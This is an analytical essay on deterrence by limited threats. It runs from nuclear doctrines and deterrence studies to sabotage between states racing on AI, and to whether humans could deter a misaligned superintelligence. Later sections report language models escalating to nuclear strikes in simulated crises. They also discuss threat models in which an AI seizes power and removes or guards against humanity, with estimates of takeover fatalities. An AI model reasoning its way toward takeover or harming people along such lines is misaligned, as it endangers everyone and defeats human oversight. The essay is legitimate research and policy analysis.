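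These figures were based more on what the weapons could do than on what the Soviet Union might gain by attacking. American analysts estimated in 1968 that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise deaths to 39 per cent but industrial damage only to 77 per cent. McNamara could use his criteria in arguments with the armed forces to justify buying no more weapons once extra ones would add little. The criteria do not show whether a much smaller force would also have deterred an attack.

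Supporters of minimum deterrence think a limited threat can be enough. For nuclear powers, this usually means relying on a second strike that stops well short of destroying the attacker's society. British military planners reasoned in the mid-1950s that hydrogen bombs were so destructive that the stockpile needed to defeat any enemy was "comparatively small". British strategic warheads peaked at about 230 in 1962. China in 2003 had at most 24 missiles that could reach another continent, and evidently thought that enough to deter the United States. Money mattered as much as theory, since neither country could have afforded to match the superpowers, and Giles and colleagues conclude that each treated its limitations as an advantage.

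McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, went further and wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. He later used the term "existential deterrence" for the caution that follows from the mere existence of survivable nuclear weapons, whatever either side's doctrine or exact number of weapons. Some Chinese strategists took a similar view and doubted that the United States would risk a single city in a conflict with China.

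Existential deterrence requires few weapons and little credibility, but the threatened loss must be enormous. If the target values a city at 100,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it is an expected loss of 100, which may well outweigh whatever is in dispute. The same chance of losing a cable worth 5 is an expected loss of 0.005. A weak state that can threaten only the cable therefore cannot deter the target by leaving its intentions vague.

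### The French doctrine

France came closest to a theory of limited costs. Pierre Gallois, an air force general who advised Charles de Gaulle, called his doctrine *la dissuasion du faible au fort*, the deterrence of the strong by the weak. France could not hope to destroy the Soviet Union, but it only had to threaten enough damage to outweigh what the Soviets would gain by conquering France. McNamara's criteria do not compare the damage with the attacker's gain.

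English-speaking writers often call this "proportional deterrence". Giles and colleagues report that many French experts reject the term, because Gallois applied "proportional" to the damage and the doctrine did not rest on strict proportionality. But French planners seem to have used a one-to-one rule. France had about 45 million people in the 1960s, so its forces had to be able to kill about 45 million Soviet civilians.

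The Soviet Union then had roughly 230 million people, so the French requirement was about a fifth of the population, at the lower end of McNamara's range. The French planners tried to match the punishment to the prize, but they arrived at almost the same number of deaths as a doctrine meant to destroy a society, because the prize was a whole country and they measured it in lives.

Counting one French life as worth one Soviet life gives a definite number of weapons to build, but it leaves out what the Soviet leaders valued. A maximiser might have weighed the losses differently. If the leaders mainly wanted French factories and ports, conquest may have been worth far less to them than 45 million of their own citizens, and a much smaller French force would have been enough. If they cared little about those citizens, even the full force might not have deterred them.

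Deterring an attacker with damage equal to the prize also requires retaliation to be more likely than a successful conquest, because the condition $qC > sG$ reduces to $q > s$ when $C$ equals $G$. Gallois's doctrine therefore required that the weapons could survive an attack, that France's vital interests were visibly at stake, and that its leaders were able and willing to launch.

French presidents repeatedly declared that they were determined to use nuclear weapons, because the threat was hard to believe. France had survived German occupation from 1940 to 1944, but it would not have survived a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. To carry out the threat, a president facing defeat would have had to prefer that exchange to another occupation. France also planned a single nuclear strike as a final warning, to show that it was willing to use such weapons without yet starting a full exchange.

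The one-to-one rule is also hard to apply to allies. De Gaulle suggested that the French force would in effect protect all six members of the European Community. Under his own doctrine, deterring an attacker who hoped to gain all six would have required threatening damage equal to their combined value, but planners had sized the force for France alone. Gallois thought nuclear deterrence was incompatible with alliances.

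The comparison between damage and prize still applies to disputes as small as the one over the island, where the small state only needs to be able to harm the cable.

### The assumptions side by side

The table compares classical deterrence theory and the French doctrine with using a limited cost to deter a maximiser that is indifferent to its own survival.

| Assumption | Classical theory | French doctrine | Limited cost against a maximiser |
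|---|---|---|---|
| Value of survival | Leaders put national survival above almost any gain | The same | Survival matters only as far as it serves the target's goals |
| Size of cost | Far greater than any gain | About equal to what the conquest is worth | Slightly more than $sG/q$ |
| Source of credibility | A small chance of retaliation is enough | The nation's existence is at stake and its president is resolute | Punishing is worthwhile in itself, or an earlier commitment forces it |
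| Vulnerability of the threatener | Its cities are exposed but its weapons survive | Its cities are exposed and only a small force survives | The target may be able to disarm it |
| Stability of relative power | Both sides keep a second-strike capability | The gap is wide but the small force can still get through | The balance may change quickly |

The first row affects what to threaten. Britain, France and China all aimed to hold the rival's capital at risk, which makes sense against leaders who live there and want to survive. A maximiser with copies elsewhere would value the capital only for what it contributes to the maximiser's goals, which might be less than a power station contributes.

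The last row matters because limited threats are also easier to cancel. A missile defence that can stop 20 warheads barely affects an arsenal of 2,000, but it removes most of the threat from a force of 24 single-warhead missiles. When the Soviet Union built its defences around Moscow, Britain paid for an expensive redesign of its warheads and France put several warheads on each submarine missile. In 2003, China worried about American missile defences for the same reason. A country that makes only the smallest threat it thinks necessary has to keep checking that the threat is still large enough.

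Limited threats have the advantage against small challenges. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued early in the nuclear age that the more the hydrogen bomb reduced the likelihood of all-out war, the more it increased the possibility of limited war through local aggression. A rival can exploit this with salami tactics, a series of small encroachments. A threat as modest as cutting off a month's trade might prevent them.

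### Historical tests

The best-known early study of what makes deterrence work, published by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett in 1984, covered 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the target. They judged that deterrence had succeeded in 31 of them (57 per cent). Success depended less on whether the defender had nuclear weapons than on the local balance of forces and the defender's close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting. If that is right, the size of the worst available punishment mattered less than the defender's visible interest in the outcome.

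Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and in 1990 accepted fewer than a dozen as genuine tests. A state that never meant to attack has not been deterred, even if it made threats, and they thought most of the cases lacked evidence of a serious intention to attack. Huth and Russett defended their coding and their reading of the history. The dispute is hard to settle because leaders rarely record that they were about to invade and changed their minds. It also affects the success rate, which would fall from 57 per cent to 48 per cent (21 out of 44) if nobody had planned an attack in ten of the 31 successes.

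Lebow and Stein's own case studies have the opposite weakness. The studies concentrate on crises in which deterrence had failed, so they can show how it fails but not how often. Lebow and Stein used them to argue that leaders under pressure at home talk themselves into ignoring credible threats.

Even perfect coding would leave a selection problem, which Fearon set out in the 1990s. A crisis enters the data only after a challenger has made an open threat, and the challengers that are easiest to deter never make one. Suppose there are 100 potential challengers. Against a weak defender, 80 stay quiet and 20 make threats, of whom ten back down. Against a strong defender, 95 stay quiet and five make threats, of whom only one backs down, because only the most determined challengers threaten a strong defender.

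| | Weak defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers that never make a threat | 80 | 95 |
| Challengers that make one and back down | 10 | 1 |
| Challengers that attack | 10 | 4 |
| Success rate among visible crises | 50% | 20% |
| Success rate among all potential challengers | 90% | 96% |

Anyone who looks only at the visible crises will conclude that the strong defender's threats work badly.

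Stephen Quackenbush designed his 2011 study partly to avoid this. He identified pairs of states that had some reason to come into conflict, including pairs that stayed at peace, and estimated how each state ranked the possible outcomes. He then compared what happened with the predictions of Zagare and Kilgour's theory and found that the record "generally supported" them. Zagare calls this the most persuasive evidence for the theory, though he is not a neutral judge because he helped develop it. Nobody can observe a government's utilities directly, so the result depends on how well Quackenbush's measures approximate them.

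Zagare also cites findings that bear on unequal rivals. Paul Senese and Quackenbush examined 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992 and found that settlements imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones. They had expected this, because an imposed settlement usually leaves only one side to deter. Huth found in 1988 that defenders did best when they bargained firmly but flexibly and answered military moves in kind. This mildly supports the use of measured threats, since it suggests that a defender can succeed without always threatening the worst it can do.

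All these studies concern governments that faced the possibility of war. They are weak evidence about a penalty as small as a cut cable, and even weaker evidence about an agent that does not mind being destroyed.

### Simulated crises between language models

In simulations, the target of deterrence can at least be something other than a government. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and the seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and fear of a surprise attack.

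On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. When a model chose a nuclear action, the program sometimes replaced it with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only that model.

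Nuclear threats rarely made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn. After tactical nuclear weapons were used, the figure was lower, at 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in an appendix. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and 27 per cent were followed by a de-escalation. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In the few cases where deterrence worked, the threatener had usually already shown that it would follow through.

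The 25 per cent figure is a poor measure of deterrence because it counts only retreats. It is closer to a measure of compellence, and Payne suggests that the models used nuclear weapons to compel. In one 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Every turn on which a side repeated that warning would count as a failure to de-escalate, although neither side fired a nuclear weapon. The 268 actions also come from only 21 games, so one long stand-off can contribute dozens of them. Without knowing how often opponents de-escalate after ordinary military moves, we also cannot tell whether the nuclear actions made de-escalation more or less likely.

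The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. The models could not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see territory change hands. Most games ended in a knockout, which left the loser no turn in which to retaliate. For a model trying to win, a well-timed strike could therefore bring a large gain without the punishment that a second-strike capability is meant to guarantee. The size condition predicts that threats will often fail in a game like this, whoever is playing.

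Several of the scenarios made restraint look worthless as well. In one, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and in another, backing down would set off a wave of defections by allies. Such framing may explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently when games had a deadline. It was cautious in games without one and lost all four of its matches against other models, but in games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. A maximiser would behave in roughly this way, because a target that is about to lose for good gives up little by challenging. But the deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

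A simulation like this can show that a model is capable of a pattern of behaviour and that changing the set-up changes the pattern, but not how often real crises would end the same way. It also does not test maximisers, because nobody knows what, if anything, these models were maximising. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

Earlier studies support Payne's findings but are not replications of them. Payne cites Rivera and colleagues, who found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict games. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Payne has published the code and results, so other researchers can rerun the games under different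 rules. A useful rerun for testing small credible costs would keep one scenario fixed, give the victim of a knockout a chance to retaliate, and vary only the size of the punishment and how reliably it follows.

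## Threats of sabotage between states building advanced AI

States racing to build advanced AI could threaten the computers on which their rivals train AI systems, a much smaller target than the cities that nuclear powers threaten. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will do this, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it is finished.

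The challenge is one state's attempt to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues think its rivals could not accept this, because a state that controlled a superintelligence might develop weapons that made their nuclear forces useless, and a superintelligence that escaped control could kill everyone. They worry most about a state getting there through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

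### From detection to response

A rival would start by spying on the project. If it saw something dangerous, it could use hackers or insiders to sabotage the training covertly, so that the finished system performed badly. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

| Step | What it does to the racing state | Kind of threat |
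|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reveals what the project is doing | Neither, but the other steps depend on it |
| Covert sabotage | Slows or spoils training | Denial |
| Open cyberattack | Stops work for a time | Mostly denial |
| Missile strike on data centres | Destroys expensive equipment | Denial, with some punishment |
| Attack on other assets | Causes harm outside AI | Punishment |

Most of MAIM is deterrence by denial, although its name imitates "mutual assured destruction". Except at the top of the escalation ladder, a state racing to build advanced AI risks losing only time and money.

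Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states are already in this position but need to manage it. They propose that each side make known how its responses would escalate and build its data centres far from cities. They also want the two sides to agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Finally, they propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies.

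The inspections matter for deterrence as well as for safety. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival wrecks. If that is right, the threat is not capable, because a state loses no more by defying it. For the threat to deter, a state that holds back has to keep something it would otherwise lose, such as the income from its commercial data centres. It will expect to keep that income only if its rivals can tell those data centres apart from a bid for dominance.

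### Delay against dominance

Sabotage changes the size condition, because it lowers the chance of success as well as imposing a cost. Let $s_0$ be the racing state's chance of winning if nobody interferes, and $s_1$ its chance after sabotage. With $q$, $C$ and $G$ as before, it holds back if

$$qC > \left[(1-q)s_0 + q s_1\right]G$$

Suppose a state values winning at 1,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of winning if left alone. If it races, there is a 90 per cent chance of sabotage that destroys equipment worth 20. If sabotage only delays the project and leaves a 40 per cent chance of winning, racing has an expected gain of 410 and an expected loss of 18. Even if sabotage always ended the project, racing would still be worth 50 − 18 = 32, because there is a 10 per cent chance that no sabotage occurs. A risk-neutral maximiser would choose not to race only if the chance of sabotage that ends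 the project were above 96 per cent.

Sabotage is unlikely to be that decisive. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games about AI, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. MIRI admits this is a limited sample.

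Delay matters in a close race. A state with a three-month lead falls behind if sabotage delays it by six months. But being behind gives it the same reason to attack its rival's project. If each delays the other by six months, the first state leads by three months again.

### Would the saboteur go through with it?

MAIM has an advantage over the cable threat because the saboteur acts while it can still prevent the loss. The saboteur therefore needs no automatic device or desire for revenge to follow through.

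The saboteur must accept some risk of war. Suppose it would lose 1,000 units of value if it were dominated and 5,000 in a war. A cyberattack that lowers the rival's chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent reduces the saboteur's expected loss by 100, so the attack is worthwhile if it carries less than a 2 per cent risk of war. A missile strike that ends the project reduces the expected loss by 500, which would justify a risk of up to 10 per cent, but a strike on another nuclear power's territory may well be riskier than that. The severe threats that might work are therefore harder to believe than the mild ones, which are credible but only cause delay.

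The racing state can weaken the threat of sabotage by protecting its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying data centres would be impractical, since construction would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and leave the site exposed to sabotage until it was finished. Cyber defences may be a better investment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that a large project could use many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. If this worked, rivals would lose the threat of cyberattack and could threaten only missile strikes, which are less credible.

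### Where to draw the line

MIRI tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence:

1. The target cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line.
2. The threatener can monitor that line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is believably able to respond.
5. It is believably willing to respond.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the target's net gain.
7. The target takes costs and benefits into account.

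The fourth, fifth and sixth cover delay and escalation, but MIRI thinks the first three are the biggest weakness. A system that gets better at programming generally also gets better at AI research, so no single step has to aim at an intelligence recursion. AI can take over research gradually, which suits salami tactics. A model can also improve considerably after its initial training, and even its developers cannot fully predict by how much, while foreign spies would know less than the developers do.

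Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the case for them circular. States are supposed to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. They could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but they would then be relying on punishment.

MIRI is less pessimistic about the seventh condition. Governments are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter one even when the expected gain favours racing. Fear of a rival could also push it to race. MIRI does not reject deterrence altogether, but it would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of computers that training requires. Those are easier to see, though enforcing such a line would delay some of the benefits of AI.

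The blogger thezvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence also requires each state to believe that at least one rival takes superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it. North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. A sincere threat of sabotage could still fail if the racing state did not believe it.

### Delaney's three claims

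In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the prediction into three claims, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. His probabilities are personal judgments.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone (about 70 per cent). Espionage should show China what American developers are doing, but forecasting the consequences is much harder, and many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.
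- If so, China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent). No government would trust a dominant rival to leave it alone. But China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying American models.
- If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent). Most Americans do not care about dominating the world through AI, though hawks might prevail, or the government might not believe China's threats.

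Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The first two alone give 42 per cent, and the second claim already includes a six-month delay, so on these figures China is considerably more likely to slow the United States down than to make it stop. The second claim also requires actual attacks, so it would count as false if the threat alone kept the United States from racing. The 25 per cent figure may therefore understate the chance that deterrence works.

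Delaney adds that China might be more willing to consider attacks on American soil if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Such a war may not be independent of the AI race, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

### A temporary restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but doubt that sabotage could hold AI back permanently. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced systems without giant data centres, and destroying the data centres would not stop that progress. In the meantime, the threats could lead to war by mistake. One state might wrongly believe that its rival was training a dangerous system at a particular site, perhaps because the rival had started hiding its work, and fire missiles at the site.

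They also worry that states under constant threat would train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre and overpower opponents, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power for themselves. But they don't reject deterrence, because it could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, and because racing also increases the risk of nuclear war. They cannot say which risk is greater, and prefer international agreements with verification and enforcement.

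### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja answered several critiques, including those from MIRI's David Abecassis and the RAND group, and an earlier article by Peter Wildeford and Delaney.

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either China or the United States could get far enough ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They also reject the suggestion that governments will lack the foresight to respond, because intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

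Defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive. They argue that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect international norms to change once governments understand the stakes. They also say that the risk of escalation comes from the race and exists with or without MAIM, since a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war to being left behind. This is a fair point, but it does not show that open threats make war less likely.

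The critics had also said that retaliation would be unreliable and that the victim might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM depends on neither reliable retaliation nor attribution, because the saboteur acts in advance and the project is disabled regardless of who did it. This response works for denial but fits badly with their idea that states can use escalating sabotage to communicate where the red line is. If engineers think a software bug caused a failed training run, their government has received no warning.

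They name the intelligence recursion itself as a red line. They say most projections expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But the punishment in that example is enormous, and a vague threat of a few months' delay gives a state much less reason to stay well clear of the line.

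Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a state races regardless, sabotage still shows how far its rivals are prepared to go, forces it to spend money on protection, and may steer it towards less dangerous methods. If it refuses all negotiation, its rivals will know what kind of state they face. These are real benefits, but sabotage can provide all of them without deterring anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that no state would in practice race at all costs against such a response. For that to be true, either the prize must be smaller than they suggest or the response must do much more than delay the state.

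### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of global ruin would not restrain an AI race. The contrasting case in the paper, a nuclear stand-off, is the easier one to begin with. A state thinking about a first strike has a probability $\pi$ of destroying its rival's weapons before the rival can retaliate. Success is worth $V$, retaliation costs $D$, and the strike itself costs $I$ either way. Waiting is worth 0. The state strikes only if

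$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Let $I$ be 10 and $D$ be 10,000. If a first strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize has to exceed about 1,120. If the rival's second-strike capability reduces that chance to 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 90,100. A more destructive war also raises the threshold.

In the AI race, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work people can. Now $\pi$ is the chance that the system is safe, $V$ is its value, $I$ is the investment, and $D$ is what each state loses in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

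$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The catastrophe appears in both, so it cancels. Leading is better than following whenever $V > I/\pi$, however large $D$ is.

Suppose $\pi$ is 50 per cent, $I$ is 10 and $D$ is 100. A state would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 80, for example, the leader expects −20 from deploying it and −50 from leaving it to the rival. Raising $D$ to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 20 and moves the upper one to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

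A state that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe 60 per cent of the time and its rival's only 50 per cent, and $D$ is 1,000, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 100, so it would deploy the system even if it expected no other benefit.

In Tan's account, the AI race lacks the nuclear restraint because a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, and if the rival succeeds, it has no means left to retaliate. But the model also assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state waits. Let $h$ be the probability of that, and suppose that both get 0 if neither deploys. The threshold for going first is then

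$$V > \frac{I + (1-h)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With $D$ at 1,000 and the other numbers as before, reducing $h$ from 100 to 90 per cent raises the threshold from 20 to 120. A one-in-ten chance that the rival will also hold back is enough for the prospect of catastrophe to start restraining the race again. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states cooperate if the danger is greater than the advantage of going first, and replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins. Much therefore depends on whether the race can still be stopped.

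Tan's model does not include sabotage, but sabotage would help deter the leader in two ways. It could make the rival less likely to deploy, and its cost would fall on the leader alone, so it would not cancel. An expected loss of 9 from sabotage would raise the original threshold from 20 to 38. In this model, a small private cost can deter the leader when an unlimited shared cost cannot. Tan's proposal also relies on a private cost, a large deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate.

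### If the winner does not take everything

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption, shared by MAIM and the suicide region, that coming second is disastrous. A state with very advanced AI might easily dominate one with today's systems, but not one only slightly behind. A large lead would be hard to keep while rivals can steal trained models, and turning better software into military strength also takes factories and robots. Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of an enemy's nuclear warheads working. These objections are not conclusive if an intelligence recursion would produce a huge lead within months, but a faster recursion would also increase the leader's risk of losing control.

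In Tan's model, sharing the prize slows the race. If the follower receives a share $S$ of the value, the lower threshold becomes

$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

With the original numbers, it rises from 20 to 40 if the follower gets a quarter, and to 100 if it gets 40 per cent. The suicide region disappears at about 45 per cent when $D$ is 100, but not until 49.5 per cent when $D$ is 1,000. Modest sharing helps, but a promise to share would have to bind a state that had just become dominant.

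Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with a payoff table. On the view they oppose, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and one that holds back alone gets 0. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because dominance is doubtful, and the payoff when both race to 1, because racing is dangerous. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still never worse than holding back. The two options tie at 3 if the other state holds back, and racing gives 1 against 0 if the other state races. A small threat of sabotage would break the tie, because if it lowered the payoff for racing alone to 2.9, a state would do worse by abandoning mutual restraint. The numbers are only rough rankings, but they show that a small cost could be decisive when the payoffs are otherwise equal.

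The earlier example changes in the same direction if winning is worth 30 instead of 1,000. Sabotage that merely delays the project then leaves an expected gain of 12.3, less than the expected cost of 18, so the state holds back. However, the saboteur also has less to fear. If being dominated would mean a loss of 30, a cyberattack that lowers the rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points reduces the saboteur's expected loss by only 3, and it should not accept more than a 0.06 per cent risk of war. Lower stakes therefore make small threats large enough to deter, provided that carrying them out is very unlikely to start a war.

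### Official statements in 2026

Leaders' beliefs about the value of winning the AI race matter more than its actual value, and the American president has spoken as if the winner takes everything. Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, Donald Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) sets the remark beside an executive order of November 2025 that compared the national AI effort to the Manhattan Project. Trump did not say in that answer how the United States would respond to a threat against its data centres. But a rival that believed him would have more reason to consider sabotage, and an American government that believed him would be harder to deter with threats of sabotage.

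Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the situation to a game of Chicken in which neither country is willing to swerve. The day before Trump's remark, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

If governments did reach an agreement, they would still need a penalty for breaking it. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that they publicly agree to punish any violator by more than it gained. That would satisfy the size condition if punishment were certain, but a state that had won the race might be too powerful to punish. Manheim suggests that a future superintelligence would also learn from the agreement how to remedy the violation that created it. This would do little to deter a state that expected its superintelligence to obey it.

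## Whether humans could deter a superintelligence

If a superintelligence obeyed nobody, humanity would be trying to deter the superintelligence itself. People might have no way to hurt it directly, but having built one superintelligence, they could perhaps build another.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, treats humans' ability to build another superintelligence as a reason for the first one to get rid of them. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he asked what an AI that was indifferent to people would do. He answered first that it would want the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and that people would die when it took either. He added that a rival built by humans could be a real danger to it even if humans were not. Destroying humanity also seemed easier to him than monitoring people who were trying to escape notice.

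Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied under the post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, which might have to expand a month or so later to keep the Earth habitable. He also thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. Carl Shulman added that giving every person several superintelligent police officers would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

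If an AI can easily guard against people, Soares's second motive for killing them is weaker, but so is any threat they make. Suppose people threaten to build a rival if the AI seizes their power stations, and the AI expects this to reduce its payoff by 10. It can accept that loss, guard against people so that they can't build anything, or remove them. It will choose whichever option reduces its payoff least, so the threat deters only seizures that would gain it less than that reduction. The figures in the table are invented.

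| The AI | Accept the punishment | Guard against people | Remove people | Largest gain the threat can deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Stronger | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Far stronger | 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The stronger AI loses least by removing people, as Soares expects, and the far stronger one loses least by guarding against them, as Christiano expects. People are in most danger in the middle row, where they can still threaten the AI. Christiano also thought a weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, because it could not otherwise be sure of winning. If people would build a rival whatever the AI did, their ability to build one would not deter it and would only give it a reason to attack.

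On Christiano's figures, if killing everyone gains the AI only a billionth of its resources, an expected loss of slightly more than a billionth would deter it. People under perfect guard could not impose even that. Shulman suggested that an AI might hold back because it was unsure how other powerful beings would respond, in which case the threat would come from them rather than from humans. Christiano put more weight on the AI caring slightly about people. Soares replied that he had only been describing what a wholly indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expected it to replace humans with a version it preferred.

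### Deaths in a takeover

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) roughly estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. It attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable, about five to the takeover itself, and about four to AIs actively wanting to harm people.

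The estimate is lower than Soares's because sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of what they could eventually reach. Redwood Research puts the chance that the AIs would have some small motive to spare people at 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would be too weak at about 20 per cent. It could be too weak if the AIs were very impatient, or if they were racing one another and none could risk the delay.

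A loss can be a tiny share of an AI's resources and still be too large for it to accept. Suppose an AI values humanity's survival as much as one extra star. It won't spare humanity if that means giving up a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, even if the galaxy is only a billionth of what it can reach. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however large they were, would not be a maximiser whose utility rises in proportion to its resources. Likewise, a threat of a fixed penalty deters such a maximiser only if the penalty exceeds the whole gain from ignoring the threat, however small a share of the AI's wealth that gain is.

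*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also argues that an AI with a strong enough advantage could guard people and keep them alive with few resources, but would do so only if it cared about them enough to prefer this to letting them die out. John Clark Levin disagrees with the Redwood estimate because he expects people to fight back, so he thinks a takeover would probably lead either to relatively few deaths or to extinction. If he is right, people might provoke an AI by resisting it even if they are too weak to deter it.

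### A sanctions game

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts from a situation that is better for humanity. An AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. If it steals the zinc, people can do nothing or impose sanctions, which means taking the zinc back and punishing the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity.

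Thompson leaves the payoffs as letters. The table adds numbers that fit his ordering.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | $E_a$ = 4 | $E_h$ = 4 |
| It steals and people do nothing | $S_a$ = 10 | $-H_h$ = −8 |
| It steals and people impose sanctions | $-P_a$ = −1 | $-C_h$ = −3 |

By backward induction, the AI trades if two conditions hold:

$$E_a > -P_a \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_h < H_h$$

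The first condition is that the AI does better by trading (4) than by stealing and being punished (−1). The second is that people lose less by imposing sanctions (3) than by putting up with the theft (8). These are Zagare's capability and credibility conditions, and both hold here.

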